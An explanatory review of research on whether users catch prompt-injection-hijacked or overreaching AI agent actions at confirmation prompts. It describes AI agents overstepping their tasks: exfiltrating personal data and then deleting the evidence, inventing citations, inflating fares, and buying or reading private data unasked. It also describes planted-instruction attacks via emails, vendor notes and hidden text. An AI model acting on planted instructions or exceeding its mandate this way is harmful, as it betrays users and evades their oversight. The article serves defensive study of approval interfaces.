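# How well users recognize hijacked AI agent actions in confirmation prompts

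## What is a confirmation prompt supposed to catch?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, operates other software for a person. The person describes a task in ordinary words. The model picks a tool, such as one that opens a web page, reads the inbox, runs a command, or sends a file. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. This cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished. Coding agents edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, browser agents click through websites, and assistants with access to a mail account read and send email.

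Many of these products pause before a risky step and show a confirmation prompt, which asks the user to approve or refuse the step. These prompts exist because agents sometimes do things their users did not want, either through their own error or because an attacker has steered them, and only the user knows for certain what the task was meant to include. Whether that knowledge helps depends largely on what the prompt shows.

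### How planted text redirects an agent

A language model receives the user's request, the web page it has just opened and the email it has just read all as text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from data. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) lists this unavoidable mixing among the reasons why permissions are harder to design for agents than for ordinary software. An attacker exploits it by planting instructions in something the agent will probably read. Planted text that the agent follows as if it came from its user is called a prompt injection, and an action that results from it is a hijacked action.

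The planted text can look like ordinary office mail. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email attack that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email follows up on restructuring materials, lists action items, and then says the reader's assistant has full authorization to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for anything about a new employee process. OpenAI says filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss attacks this well developed, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. A user reading a confirmation prompt faces a similar problem but has the advantage of knowing what the task was.

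OpenAI analyses these attacks in terms of a source and a sink. The source is the attacker's way of influencing the agent, here the email. The sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. A confirmation prompt guards the sink, on the assumption that planted text will sometimes mislead the agent and a safeguard is then needed to prevent damage.

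### The invoice example

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) introduces its experiment on approval screens with an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent opens a note from a vendor that contains planted instructions, and it follows them by copying raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. It then proposes to send report.csv to the auditor, and the software asks the user to approve.

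The attacker in this setting controls some of what the agent reads. The attacker cannot change the restriction that the user stated, or the software that records and executes the agent's actions, and succeeds only if the forbidden transfer takes place. A proposal that the user refuses counts as a failed attack. (What the attacker gains from an honest auditor holding the rows is not obvious, but the transfer breaks the user's restriction all the same.)

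So the outcome depends on the user's answer to one request, and that request looks fine. The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is plausible.

### What the prompt shows

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code illustrates the confirmation prompt with a harmless command. The prompt is titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program for running typed commands) and shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command itself, `npm test`. The user then sees the question "Do you want to proceed?" and up to four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to a mode in which software reviews actions in the user's place; and no. For a command like this one, the second answer saves a rule that also covers future sessions in the same project, so one keystroke can approve many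 later commands without the user seeing them.

Agent products differ in how much their confirmation prompts show. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed the public documentation of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Some prompts ask whether to allow an action but give no context, which in their judgement leaves the user essentially guessing. Many coding agents print the raw command, which a programmer can assess but most other people cannot. A few prompts also explain the risk. For file changes, some products show the old and new text side by side or line by line, and the coding agent Devin presents a whole plan for approval before it starts. Users get the most information when approving file edits and plans, and the least in the everyday prompt about a single command.

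Browser agents can act without the confirmation prompts their makers describe. When OpenAI launched its browser agent in July 2025, it said in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that ChatGPT "requests permission before taking actions of consequence". When Michael and Roesner tried the agent mode in May and June 2026, they found no way to set permissions for its remote browser or to approve or deny its actions there. The agent opened Gmail in that browser without asking, although ChatGPT needed permission to open it elsewhere. Their test was a walkthrough of a closed product by two researchers, so it cannot establish how the agent behaved for everyone or at launch. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, now lists the product as no longer available and points users to its replacements.

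### Local and cumulative violations

Suppose the vendor's note had told the agent to send the file to an address that the attacker owns. The prompt would then name an unfamiliar recipient, and a user who read it could see that the action was wrong without knowing anything about the earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues call this a local violation, meaning that a user can detect it from the proposed action and its details alone. Local violations can still be hard to notice, for example when the attacker's address differs from the auditor's by one letter.

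The invoice case, as Hossain and colleagues wrote it, is a cumulative violation. No single detail of the request is wrong, but the raw rows that went into the attachment violate the restriction the user stated at the start. To catch this, a user has to know what the original instruction allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. Hossain and colleagues argue that a conventional prompt shows only part of what is about to happen and leaves out the other two. Printing the recipient in bold would help a user spot the attacker's address, but it would not help in this case.

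Whether a violation is local or cumulative depends on what the prompt displays, though. If the prompt included a preview of report.csv, the user would see the raw rows and only have to remember having asked for totals. This cumulative violation would then be nearly local. A preview would not help in every case. If the agent computed totals from records the user had placed off limits, the file would still look correct.

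### How much products rely on approval

Of the 21 systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 15 ask for approval while the agent is running, 16 let people limit the files, tools or networks the agent can reach, and 14 accept written rules about what it may do. Wang and colleagues call approval the most widely deployed mechanism, although by their own count one more system has limits on reach. Their position paper argues for keeping people involved, and they counted a mechanism as present if the documentation describes it. The paper has no data on how often users see a prompt or leave it switched on.

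Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents, and all but ChatGPT's agent mode relied on user approval at least some of the time. However, the Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the call as not requiring approval. Creating a draft is less serious than sending one, but the user had no chance to review the action first.

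OpenAI says that in most of the attacks it knows of, ChatGPT's safety training makes the agent refuse. For the rest, the company built Safe Url, which looks for cases where information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and has the agent try another way. OpenAI describes these cases as rare, so a user of such a product seldom sees a confirmation prompt, and only after the safety training has failed.

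During 2026, coding agents also moved toward having a model review actions in place of the user. Claude Code's Manual mode still asks for approval before most file edits, commands and network access. But according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. Wang and colleagues' claim that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe is therefore out of date, at least for the many actions the classifier now decides. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and an approval policy controls when it must stop and ask, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. An optional feature, described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, sends eligible requests to a reviewer agent instead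 of the user. Michael and Roesner found that this feature was off by default.

In auto mode, users still get a confirmation prompt when an explicit rule requires one, and also after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about their systems. Users who have read this have a reason to approve the agent's actions, even though repeated blocks seem like a strong warning.

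The classifier also rereads the conversation at each check. If the user has stated a limit there, such as "summary totals only," the classifier treats it as a reason to block, unless the software has since shortened the conversation and dropped that message. A user who sees "send report.csv to the auditor" at a conventional prompt has to remember the limit.

### Four outcomes and two rates

A request for approval is either hijacked or legitimate, and the user either approves or refuses it. That gives four outcomes.

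| | User refuses | User approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Hijacked action** | Detection | Unsafe approval |
| **Legitimate action** | False refusal | Correct approval |

The detection rate is the share of hijacked actions that people refuse, or the upper left cell divided by the total of the upper row. The unsafe approval rate is the share of hijacked actions that people approve. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate actions that people refuse, or the lower left cell divided by the total of the lower row.

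A detection rate means little without the false refusal rate. In a hypothetical test with ten hijacked and ten legitimate requests, one participant refuses seven hijacked requests and one legitimate request, while another refuses seven of each. Both have a detection rate of 70%, but their false refusal rates are 10% and 70%, and the second participant has not told the two kinds of request apart at all. A third participant who refuses all twenty requests has a detection rate of 100% and a false refusal rate of 100%. Hossain and colleagues report approvals of legitimate requests alongside unsafe approvals because an interface can look safer if it makes people reject everything. In psychology, signal detection theory separates sensitivity (how well a person tells hijacked from legitimate requests) from the threshold (how suspicious a request must look before the person refuses it).

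False refusals also cause problems outside the laboratory. A user who refuses every request to send data never gets the totals to the auditor. According to Anthropic's documentation, answering no without a comment to a Claude Code prompt from the main conversation stops the agent's turn, so the user has to restart it. Users can often avoid these interruptions easily, because the same prompt may offer an option to switch to automatic review.

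### Refusing, noticing and identifying

A user can refuse a hijacked action without recognizing an attack. The user in the invoice example might press no because the file name is vague, or because it is late and sending can wait until morning. An experiment that records only decisions would count either refusal as a detection.

Users can notice a problem and still approve the action. A user may think that report.csv is oddly large for a few totals but approve it anyway because they trust the agent or want to finish. Researchers can measure noticing by asking participants after a task whether anything seemed wrong. The noticing rate is the share of hijacked tasks in which a participant reports something, and measuring it doesn't require a confirmation prompt. Users can also refuse an action without having noticed anything in particular, so the noticing rate and the detection rate are not interchangeable.

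Identifying the attack is much harder, because the user has to work out that the vendor's note contained instructions and that the agent followed them. The same raw rows could have ended up in the file through overreach, where an agent goes beyond the request with no attacker involved, and the prompt would look identical. Refusing is right in both cases, but the next steps differ. A user who has traced the rows to the vendor's note can delete it and check what else the agent did after reading it. If the user only refuses, the note stays among the documents, and the agent may read it again and propose the same transfer under another file name.

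## How many hijacked actions do people approve when asked to decide?

Few experiments have shown people individual agent actions and recorded which ones they approved. Hossain and colleagues, who wrote the invoice example, ran the one closest to this question. People who saw a conventional confirmation prompt approved 55% of the hijacked actions, compared with 24% for people who saw the most informative screen. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people who had to decide on every action approved about 40% of those the agent had added on its own initiative. Players of a browser game about coding agents missed roughly a third of the dangerous commands.

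These figures come from very different tests, and each depends heavily on what the participants could see.

### Four screens for the same requests

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Participants acted as reviewers of an agent that worked with email and calendars, cloud documents and purchases. After two practice rounds, each person approved or refused 12 proposed actions, six legitimate and six malicious. A session took about 20 minutes.

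The conventional prompt gave only a short description of the action. The second screen added the exact arguments the agent passes to the tool, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a full chronological log of the agent's steps.

The fourth screen, which Hossain and colleagues designed and call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contains the same facts as the log but arranges them around the outcome. In the invoice case, the user's restriction is at the top in its original wording. The ledger shows one statement just above the buttons: the attachment derives from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer it to the approved auditor. The reviewer can open the logged events behind that statement. The ledger never labels the transfer a violation. If it did, participants could simply follow the label, and comparing the ledger with the log would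 no longer test whether arranging the same facts helps.

| | Conventional prompt | Exact arguments | Chronological log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked actions approved (of 120) | 66 (55.0%) | 52 (43.3%) | 39 (32.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Legitimate actions approved (of 120) | 110 (91.7%) | 108 (90.0%) | 105 (87.5%) | 103 (85.8%) |
| Correct decisions | 68.3% | 73.3% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Comprehension accuracy | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
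| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload (raw NASA-TLX) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

The workload figure comes from a standard six-item questionnaire where higher scores mean a more demanding task. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a participant's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who stated 50% confidence every time would score 0.25, and people with the conventional prompt did only slightly better.

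Unsafe approvals fell by 37 between the first screen and the last. Adding facts accounted for 27 of those, and rearranging the facts accounted for the other ten. However, people given the facts in a log took more than twice as long to decide as people with the conventional prompt, and they found the work much more demanding.

Participants with more information were also readier to refuse in general. With the conventional prompt they refused 64 of 240 requests, and with the ledger 108, when the right number was 120. Sensitivity separates this readiness from real improvement:

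d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false refusal rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who cannot tell hijacked from legitimate requests has a d′ of 0. The pooled counts give a d′ of about 1.26 for the conventional prompt, 1.45 with exact arguments, 1.60 with the log and 1.77 with the ledger. So people did get better at telling the requests apart. But if ledger users had kept their false refusals down to the conventional prompt's 8.3%, the same sensitivity would mean unsafe approvals of about 35%, not 24%. (This is a rough guide, since the false refusals differ by only seven requests.)

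### Missing evidence and missed evidence

The 55% should be interpreted with care because many participants who approved a hijacked action on the conventional prompt lacked the evidence to recognize it and had not overlooked anything. About two thirds of the malicious requests were cumulative violations, and this prompt showed neither the user's restriction nor the agent's earlier steps.

They did have some cue, however. Even if they refused all of the 40 or so local violations, they must also have refused 14 cumulative ones to reach their total of 54 correct refusals. That is a refusal rate of about 18% for cumulative violations, compared with 8% for legitimate requests. Perhaps some of the short descriptions sounded odd.

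With the log or the ledger, everything needed for a correct decision was on the screen, and people still approved between a quarter and a third of the hijacked actions. Hossain and colleagues break these approvals down by type of violation:

| Hijacked actions approved | Chronological log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Local violations | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Cumulative violations | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
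| Workflows with 12 steps | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Violations that depend on a chain of several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

Participants approved 17 of 80 local violations, even though the action and its arguments were enough to show that something was wrong and the user's instruction was there for comparison. Cumulative violations were harder to catch on both screens.

The ledger seemed to help most in long workflows, where someone reading the log has to piece together the most history. It made no difference for violations that passed through several intermediate files or steps. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead. Because the categories overlap and the counts are small, these results are little more than a reason to run another experiment.

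### Why the last step is uncertain

Ten fewer unsafe approvals among 20 people is half a request per person. The decisions also aren't independent, because a trusting participant may approve all six malicious requests. Two or three more such people in one group than in the other would be enough to produce a gap this size.

Hossain and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that lets participants differ in how readily they approve and scenarios differ in difficulty. It estimates that approval of hijacked actions is 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, with a 95% credible interval for the difference from −19.7 to 3.8. Given the model and its starting assumptions, the ledger could plausibly cut these approvals by almost 20 points or raise them by almost 4. The estimates for comprehension (5.1 points higher with the ledger, interval −4.1 to 14.8) and legitimate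 approvals (1.7 points lower, interval −10.9 to 7.5) are similarly uncertain. The estimated time saving of 5.4 seconds is a little more certain, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

Hossain and colleagues also did not register their analysis in advance, and they call it exploratory. They published no interval for the larger difference, between the conventional prompt and the log, but a few unusually trusting people could not easily account for a gap of 27 approvals. Their study supports showing reviewers the facts much more strongly than it supports any particular way of arranging them.

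The ledger statements that participants saw were also correct. In a product, monitoring software would have to work out the consequences. Hossain and colleagues tested such software separately on 120 violations. It flagged 107, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. Nobody has yet measured what reviewers do when the ledger's statement is wrong, which Hossain and colleagues call a necessary next study.

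### Actions the user never asked for

Yan's experiment had no attacker, so the unwanted actions were overreach, not hijacked actions. The person at the prompt still faces a similar decision.

Yan recruited people in the United States through UserTesting, a platform that pays people to try out products, and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. The analysis covers 113 participants. Each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, which involved sorting the inbox and calendar, getting to the airport, and tidying up after the travel plans. Eleven actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for these tasks, and the other seven went beyond them.

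Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let eight run and passed ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to each of the 44 participants. In the third, 35 people first set rules by choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fit none of these categories and ran without a prompt.

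People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% under automated review and 39.6% with self-written rules. The reviewing model escalated every overreach action, so a person approved each of the 142 that ran under automated review. These participants approved nearly half of the overreach, even though they had read that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of.

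Approvals varied widely by action. The last column covers only people whose own rule for that kind of action was "ask me first."

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Self-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
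| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
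| All prompts for overreach | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

Not all of these approvals are mistakes. For example, a traveler may be glad that the assistant phoned to confirm the flight, even without being asked. Yan told participants that there were no right or wrong answers and classified the actions only by whether the assigned task required them. Excluding the phone call, people who decided on every action approved 66 of 204 overreach actions, or 32%.

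A user has no such reason to want an attacker to transfer their private data. On the other hand, Yan described each action truthfully and plainly, and an attacker is unlikely to title a request "Read your private messages".

### Why self-written rules did worse

After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval −32.1 to −8.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (−25.8 to −3.2), but this difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

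One would expect careless "do it automatically" rules to be the cause. They were a small part of it. The 35 participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and only 10 were "do it automatically". Between them, these people faced 245 overreach actions:

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask me first | 199 | 133, approved by the participant | 66, refused by the participant |
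| Do it automatically | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

A person had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran, or about 90%. An "ask me first" rule leaves the decision to a confirmation prompt, and at that prompt participants who had written rules approved 67% of overreach actions, compared with 40% among people who had written no rules.

Those two percentages are not quite comparable, because someone who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so the 67% leaves out the most cautious decisions. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because the overall blocking rate of 39.6% includes every automatic block. Even if participants had refused all 15 actions that ran automatically, the rate would have been only 46%.

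It's unclear from Yan's data why people with rules were more willing to approve. They may have felt that they had already been careful by choosing "ask me first", or they may have taken a prompt as a sign that their rule was working, but both explanations are guesses. Their earlier answers make the pattern stranger. Before the simulated day, all participants said what an assistant should do in eight similar situations. In 56 cases, a participant with rules answered "never" and later met the matching overreach action under an "ask me first" rule. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

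A weakness in the recruitment probably didn't cause the difference. Yan first assigned people to the arrangements at random, then recruited 19 of the 35 participants in the rules condition separately. Among the participants assigned at random, the gap was even larger, with people using rules doing 25.0 points worse than people using per-action approval (−40.2 to −9.8).

Rules reduced the average number of prompts participants answered from 18 to 10.9. But when Yan included the time spent writing the rules, participants with rules took 129 seconds in total, compared with 142 for those without, a difference too uncertain to show that rules saved time. Participants in all three arrangements reported a high sense of control, including those whose rules had blocked the least.

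### Coding commands in a one-minute game

By far the largest set of human decisions comes from outside academic research. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands. The game had over 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and some of these indicated that an attacker controlled the agent. The average player missed a third of the threats.

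Approval rates depended heavily on what the command looked like. Players approved 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk. They approved 35.0% of commands that went beyond the task to read files such as stored login credentials, and 33.4% of those that sent data to unknown servers or ran suspicious code.

Players missed `npm run analyze` more than any other threat, with 64.7% of them approving it. This command runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under the name "analyze". Often that script is harmless and reports the size of a program. In the game, it also sent its output to an outside address, and the agent's history just above the prompt showed the full script. Players missed this command and two similar ones 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other data-theft commands.

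This is close to a cumulative violation with the log on the screen. A familiar name made the action look harmless, although evidence of the harm was a few lines up. The players missed more of these than Hossain and colleagues' participants did with their log, but the two groups worked under very different conditions. A game lasts 60 seconds, according to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, and the totals imply about ten decisions per game, or six seconds each. People in the approval study took a median of 39 seconds with the log.

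Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked 59% of requests to use a company's internal package server and 45% of routine requests to delete old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved every command.

The large number of decisions removes most of the random error but none of the bias. Players chose to play a game about spotting threats, some of them after seeing it on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Some labels are also debatable, such as the one for a command that displays a settings file where many developers keep passwords and many others keep nothing secret. According to scalex.dev, the game is not an academic study.

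The same scalex.dev page mentions a much worse result from an internal Anthropic study, in which 1,053 testers missed 86.4% of threats when asked to approve everything. According to the page, Anthropic cited the study when it announced its switch to automatic review in August 2026. The summary doesn't describe the threats, their frequency or the testers' instructions. If the study was well designed, the other figures in this field are far too optimistic, but a one-line secondhand account isn't enough to establish that.

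### Studies that measure something else

Some studies of human approval don't provide an unsafe approval rate. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people recruited from university mailing lists and LinkedIn used two kinds of permission prompt. In the first, "Always Allow" gave the agent unlimited use of a tool. In the second, it covered only a limited set of actions, and the agent had to ask again when it went outside them. Participants chose "Always Allow" in 13.3% of decisions with the first kind and 46.3% with the second. The paper does not report how many of the agent's excessive requests they approved.

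One study replayed 50 real developer sessions and marked 291 points at which the agent went beyond what the user had already allowed. If the user had chosen "Always Allow" for the whole tool, they would have seen no prompt at any of those points. The other experiments leave out this kind of approval. Participants in Yan's per-action condition and in the study by Hossain and colleagues got a new prompt every time.

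Other papers report approvals made without human participants. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), the approvers are scripted rules and language models instructed to deny anything the user did not ask for. One scripted approver always accepts the agent's own description of an action when the screen includes one. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) uses an oracle, software that stands in for the user, and lists a study of real catch rates as future work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) has a language model play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, and uses a model of fatigue that the paper describes as "not a human study".

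None of these results are comparable to the 55% or the 40%, because a language model processes the whole prompt every time, has no other work to return to, and simulates fatigue only if a researcher programs it to. Such tests can show whether a prompt contains enough information for a correct decision, but not how often people would use that information. The system tests by Hossain and colleagues also provide no evidence about people, because software approves everything automatically in them.

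### Which way the designs push the results

Some features of the experiments probably make people look worse at catching hijacked actions than they are. Reviewers in the approval study checked someone else's invoices against a restriction they hadn't set. A real user knows the task and might refuse a suspicious transfer even when a conventional prompt omits the restriction. People may also be more careful with real money and private messages than in a simulation. The game's time limit probably also made players do worse than users who aren't in a hurry would.

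Yet participants in simulations also lose nothing when they refuse a legitimate action. People who have to restart the agent after such a refusal are likely to refuse less often, whether the request is legitimate or hijacked.

Bad requests also made up a large share of every test: half of the requests in the approval study, seven of 18 actions in Yan's simulated day, and about a third of the commands in the game. Someone who has just seen two suspicious requests has good reason to check the next one closely, and being quicker to refuse raises the detection rate. Hijacked actions are presumably rare in ordinary use, so people probably catch a smaller share of them there than they did in these tests.

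Yan's results suggest that this effect doesn't always occur. Under automated review, seven of every ten prompts concerned overreach, and participants approved slightly more of it than the people who saw all 18 actions. But the session was short, so participants had little chance to learn how common bad requests were, and the two arrangements also differed in other ways.

Yan's preliminary questions probably also made participants more cautious. Five of the eight questions described an assistant doing something the user had not asked for, such as reading private messages, much like the overreach that followed. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a survey study of what people would let an agent access, cites earlier research in which opening questions about privacy made participants behave more cautiously throughout.

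Finally, participants knew that their task was to judge requests. Hossain and colleagues gave them the role of reviewer and two practice rounds. Yan's instructions said "Your job is to make decisions as it acts", and the game is designed to test whether players can spot threats. This almost certainly raises detection, because an ordinary user is trying to get something else done when the prompt appears. The 303 participants in *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of whether people notice a deceptive agent during a task, were also trying to get something else done. In *Options, Not Clicks*, only three of the 16 participants said beforehand that they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" to make prompts go away.

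*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closer to ordinary use in that its 22 participants didn't know what the researchers were looking for. They watched recordings of OpenAI's browser agent Operator on web pages with manipulative designs (dark patterns). The study counted letting the recording run as approval and skipping the task as an objection. No attacker had redirected the agent, and the agent was partly responsible when a trick was avoided.

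Results varied widely with the design of the page. People overseeing the agent avoided every attempt to rush or shame them into a choice. Only a third avoided important terms buried where few people look, and only a quarter avoided creating an unnecessary account when a site demanded one, which several participants regarded as normal practice. These percentages are imprecise because only about a dozen people saw each design, but the demands that people let through were the ones that looked like ordinary web practice.

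## How many hijacks do people notice while they are working?

People using an agent to get a job done notice something wrong in fewer than one in ten hijacked tasks. This figure comes from *Are You Sure?*, in which 303 people worked with compromised agents without being told to look for attacks. More prominent warnings raised the share to between a fifth and a quarter.

Reviewers in the approval study by Hossain and colleagues refused 45% of hijacked actions even with the least informative prompt, but judging requests was their only task. In most of the tasks in *Are You Sure?*, participants had nothing to approve or refuse. They finished their work and then said whether anything had seemed unusual, so their answers give a noticing rate rather than a detection rate.

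Three other experiments gave people a task and recorded what they missed. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, studied attacks, but their participants filled in the web pages themselves, without an agent. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* oversaw an agent on websites that had manipulative designs but no planted instructions. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had people supervise a coding agent that made ordinary programming errors, with no attacker involved. None of these experiments measured how often people notice a hijack, but they help explain why people miss one.

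### Nine tasks with something wrong in each

The participants in *Are You Sure?* came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. About half of them used language models every day, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each person did three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes, playing a role such as a manager picking the best job candidate. A tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on the task as they naturally would. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The attacks had succeeded in 98.9% of trial runs, so almost everyone encountered them.

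Some attacks left a visible trace. In the cover-letter task, white text in a job advertisement instructed the agent to spell "University" as "Universität", and the German word appeared in the finished letter. In the web search task, a malicious page instructed the agent to switch off its search tool and invent its citations.

Other hijacks were much harder to see. The description of a ride-sharing tool contained an instruction to add $10 to a competitor's fare, and the price comparison looked normal to anyone who didn't know the real fare. In the email task, planted instructions made the agent collect personal information from other messages and send it to the attacker. The agent then deleted the attacker's email and its own reply.

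One of the nine tasks had no attacker. A secretary agent mentioned the user's recent heart surgery while booking a flight, because the software had failed to keep an earlier medical appointment separate from the booking. The study counts this as an attack, although it is closer to overreach than to a hijack.

Each participant saw one of three levels of warning:

| Warning | Participants | Tasks | Participant noticed something |
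|---|---|---|---|
| A single notice at the start | 183 | 549 | 47 (8.6%) |
| A reminder with every agent reply | 60 | 180 | 36 (20.0%) |
| An alert that interrupts at suspicious output | 60 | 180 | 45 (25.0%) |

Noticing something is easier than working out what happened. With the single notice, participants correctly described the attack in 15 of the 549 tasks (2.7%). With the interrupting alert, they did so in 31 of 180 (17.2%). The counts of 15 and 31 are calculated from the published percentages and group sizes.

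Only 24% of the people who got the single notice said they had seen it. The reminder and the alert both did clearly better, but they differed by only nine tasks, which could easily be chance.

### What the 8.6% counts

The abstract of *Are You Sure?* says that 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks. That figure matches the published numbers only as a share of tasks, because no whole number of people out of 183 comes to 8.6%. The share of participants who noticed something in at least one of their three tasks was higher but still low, at 28% (85 of 303).

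The rate also includes people who weren't sure. The study asked participants whether they had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" and counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing. Someone who answered "Unsure" because a cover letter sounded stiff would count as having noticed the attack. Since every task contained a fault, we can't tell how often people would give the same answers about an agent that was working properly.

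People with the weakest warning reported something in 47 tasks, but in 32 of those they couldn't correctly describe the attack. Presumably some had seen a symptom of it and others had seen something unrelated. So the share of tasks in which people noticed the attack is probably between 2.7% and 8.6%. It could be a little higher if some people noticed a problem but forgot it before they answered.

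The questionnaire may also have raised the detection rates. The published example, for the cover-letter task, asks whether anything seemed unusual. Two questions later, it reveals that one letter contained manipulated content and asks how severe such an attack would be. Each participant answered questions about three tasks, so if the questions came one task at a time, participants knew what the researchers were interested in before answering about the second.

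This order also weakens the study's conclusion that people know when a task is risky and don't act on that knowledge. The paper infers this from the medical task, where participants gave the attack the highest severity rating, 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks. They gave these ratings after the questionnaire had described the attack, so the ratings are weak evidence of what they were thinking while they worked.

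A more basic problem is that the paper reports two different sets of group sizes and never reconciles them. It describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results tables list 183, 60 and 60, and the published percentages fit only the second set. Random assignment is the main reason to attribute the higher noticing rates to the warnings rather than to differences between the people who saw them. If the researchers added a large batch of participants to the first group later, for example, the groups could differ in other ways too. The low noticing rate for the weakest warning is a safer result because it doesn't depend on comparing the groups.

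### What there was to see

Participants saw the interrupting alert under conditions that no product can offer. It appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, and every task contained a planted fault, so there were presumably few false alarms or none. A company whose software detected faults that reliably could block the output instead of showing an alert. In ordinary use, an alert would also interrupt harmless work, which would give people reason to doubt it.

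Even so, participants reported nothing unusual in three quarters of the tasks with an alert. How much the alert helped depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Noticed, single notice | Noticed, interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Choosing transport | 7.9% | 15% |

The alert group had 60 people split across three sets of tasks, so about 20 people did each task, and these percentages amount to roughly ten, eight, three and three people. The numbers are small, but differences in how careful participants were can't explain the contrast between the search and email tasks, because both tasks were in the same set and the same 20 or so people did them.

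*Are You Sure?* attributes the difference between tasks to the effort of checking. A participant who stops to check a citation or the spelling in a letter can quickly see a problem, while checking a travel comparison takes much more work. This is plausible, but for some tasks the evidence was also missing from view. A participant who reread the transport comparison would find a consistent set of prices, and one who looked through the mailbox would find the attacker's message gone. Like the reviewers in the approval study who had a conventional prompt and no log, these participants couldn't see the evidence they needed, and an interruption would only give them more time to look.

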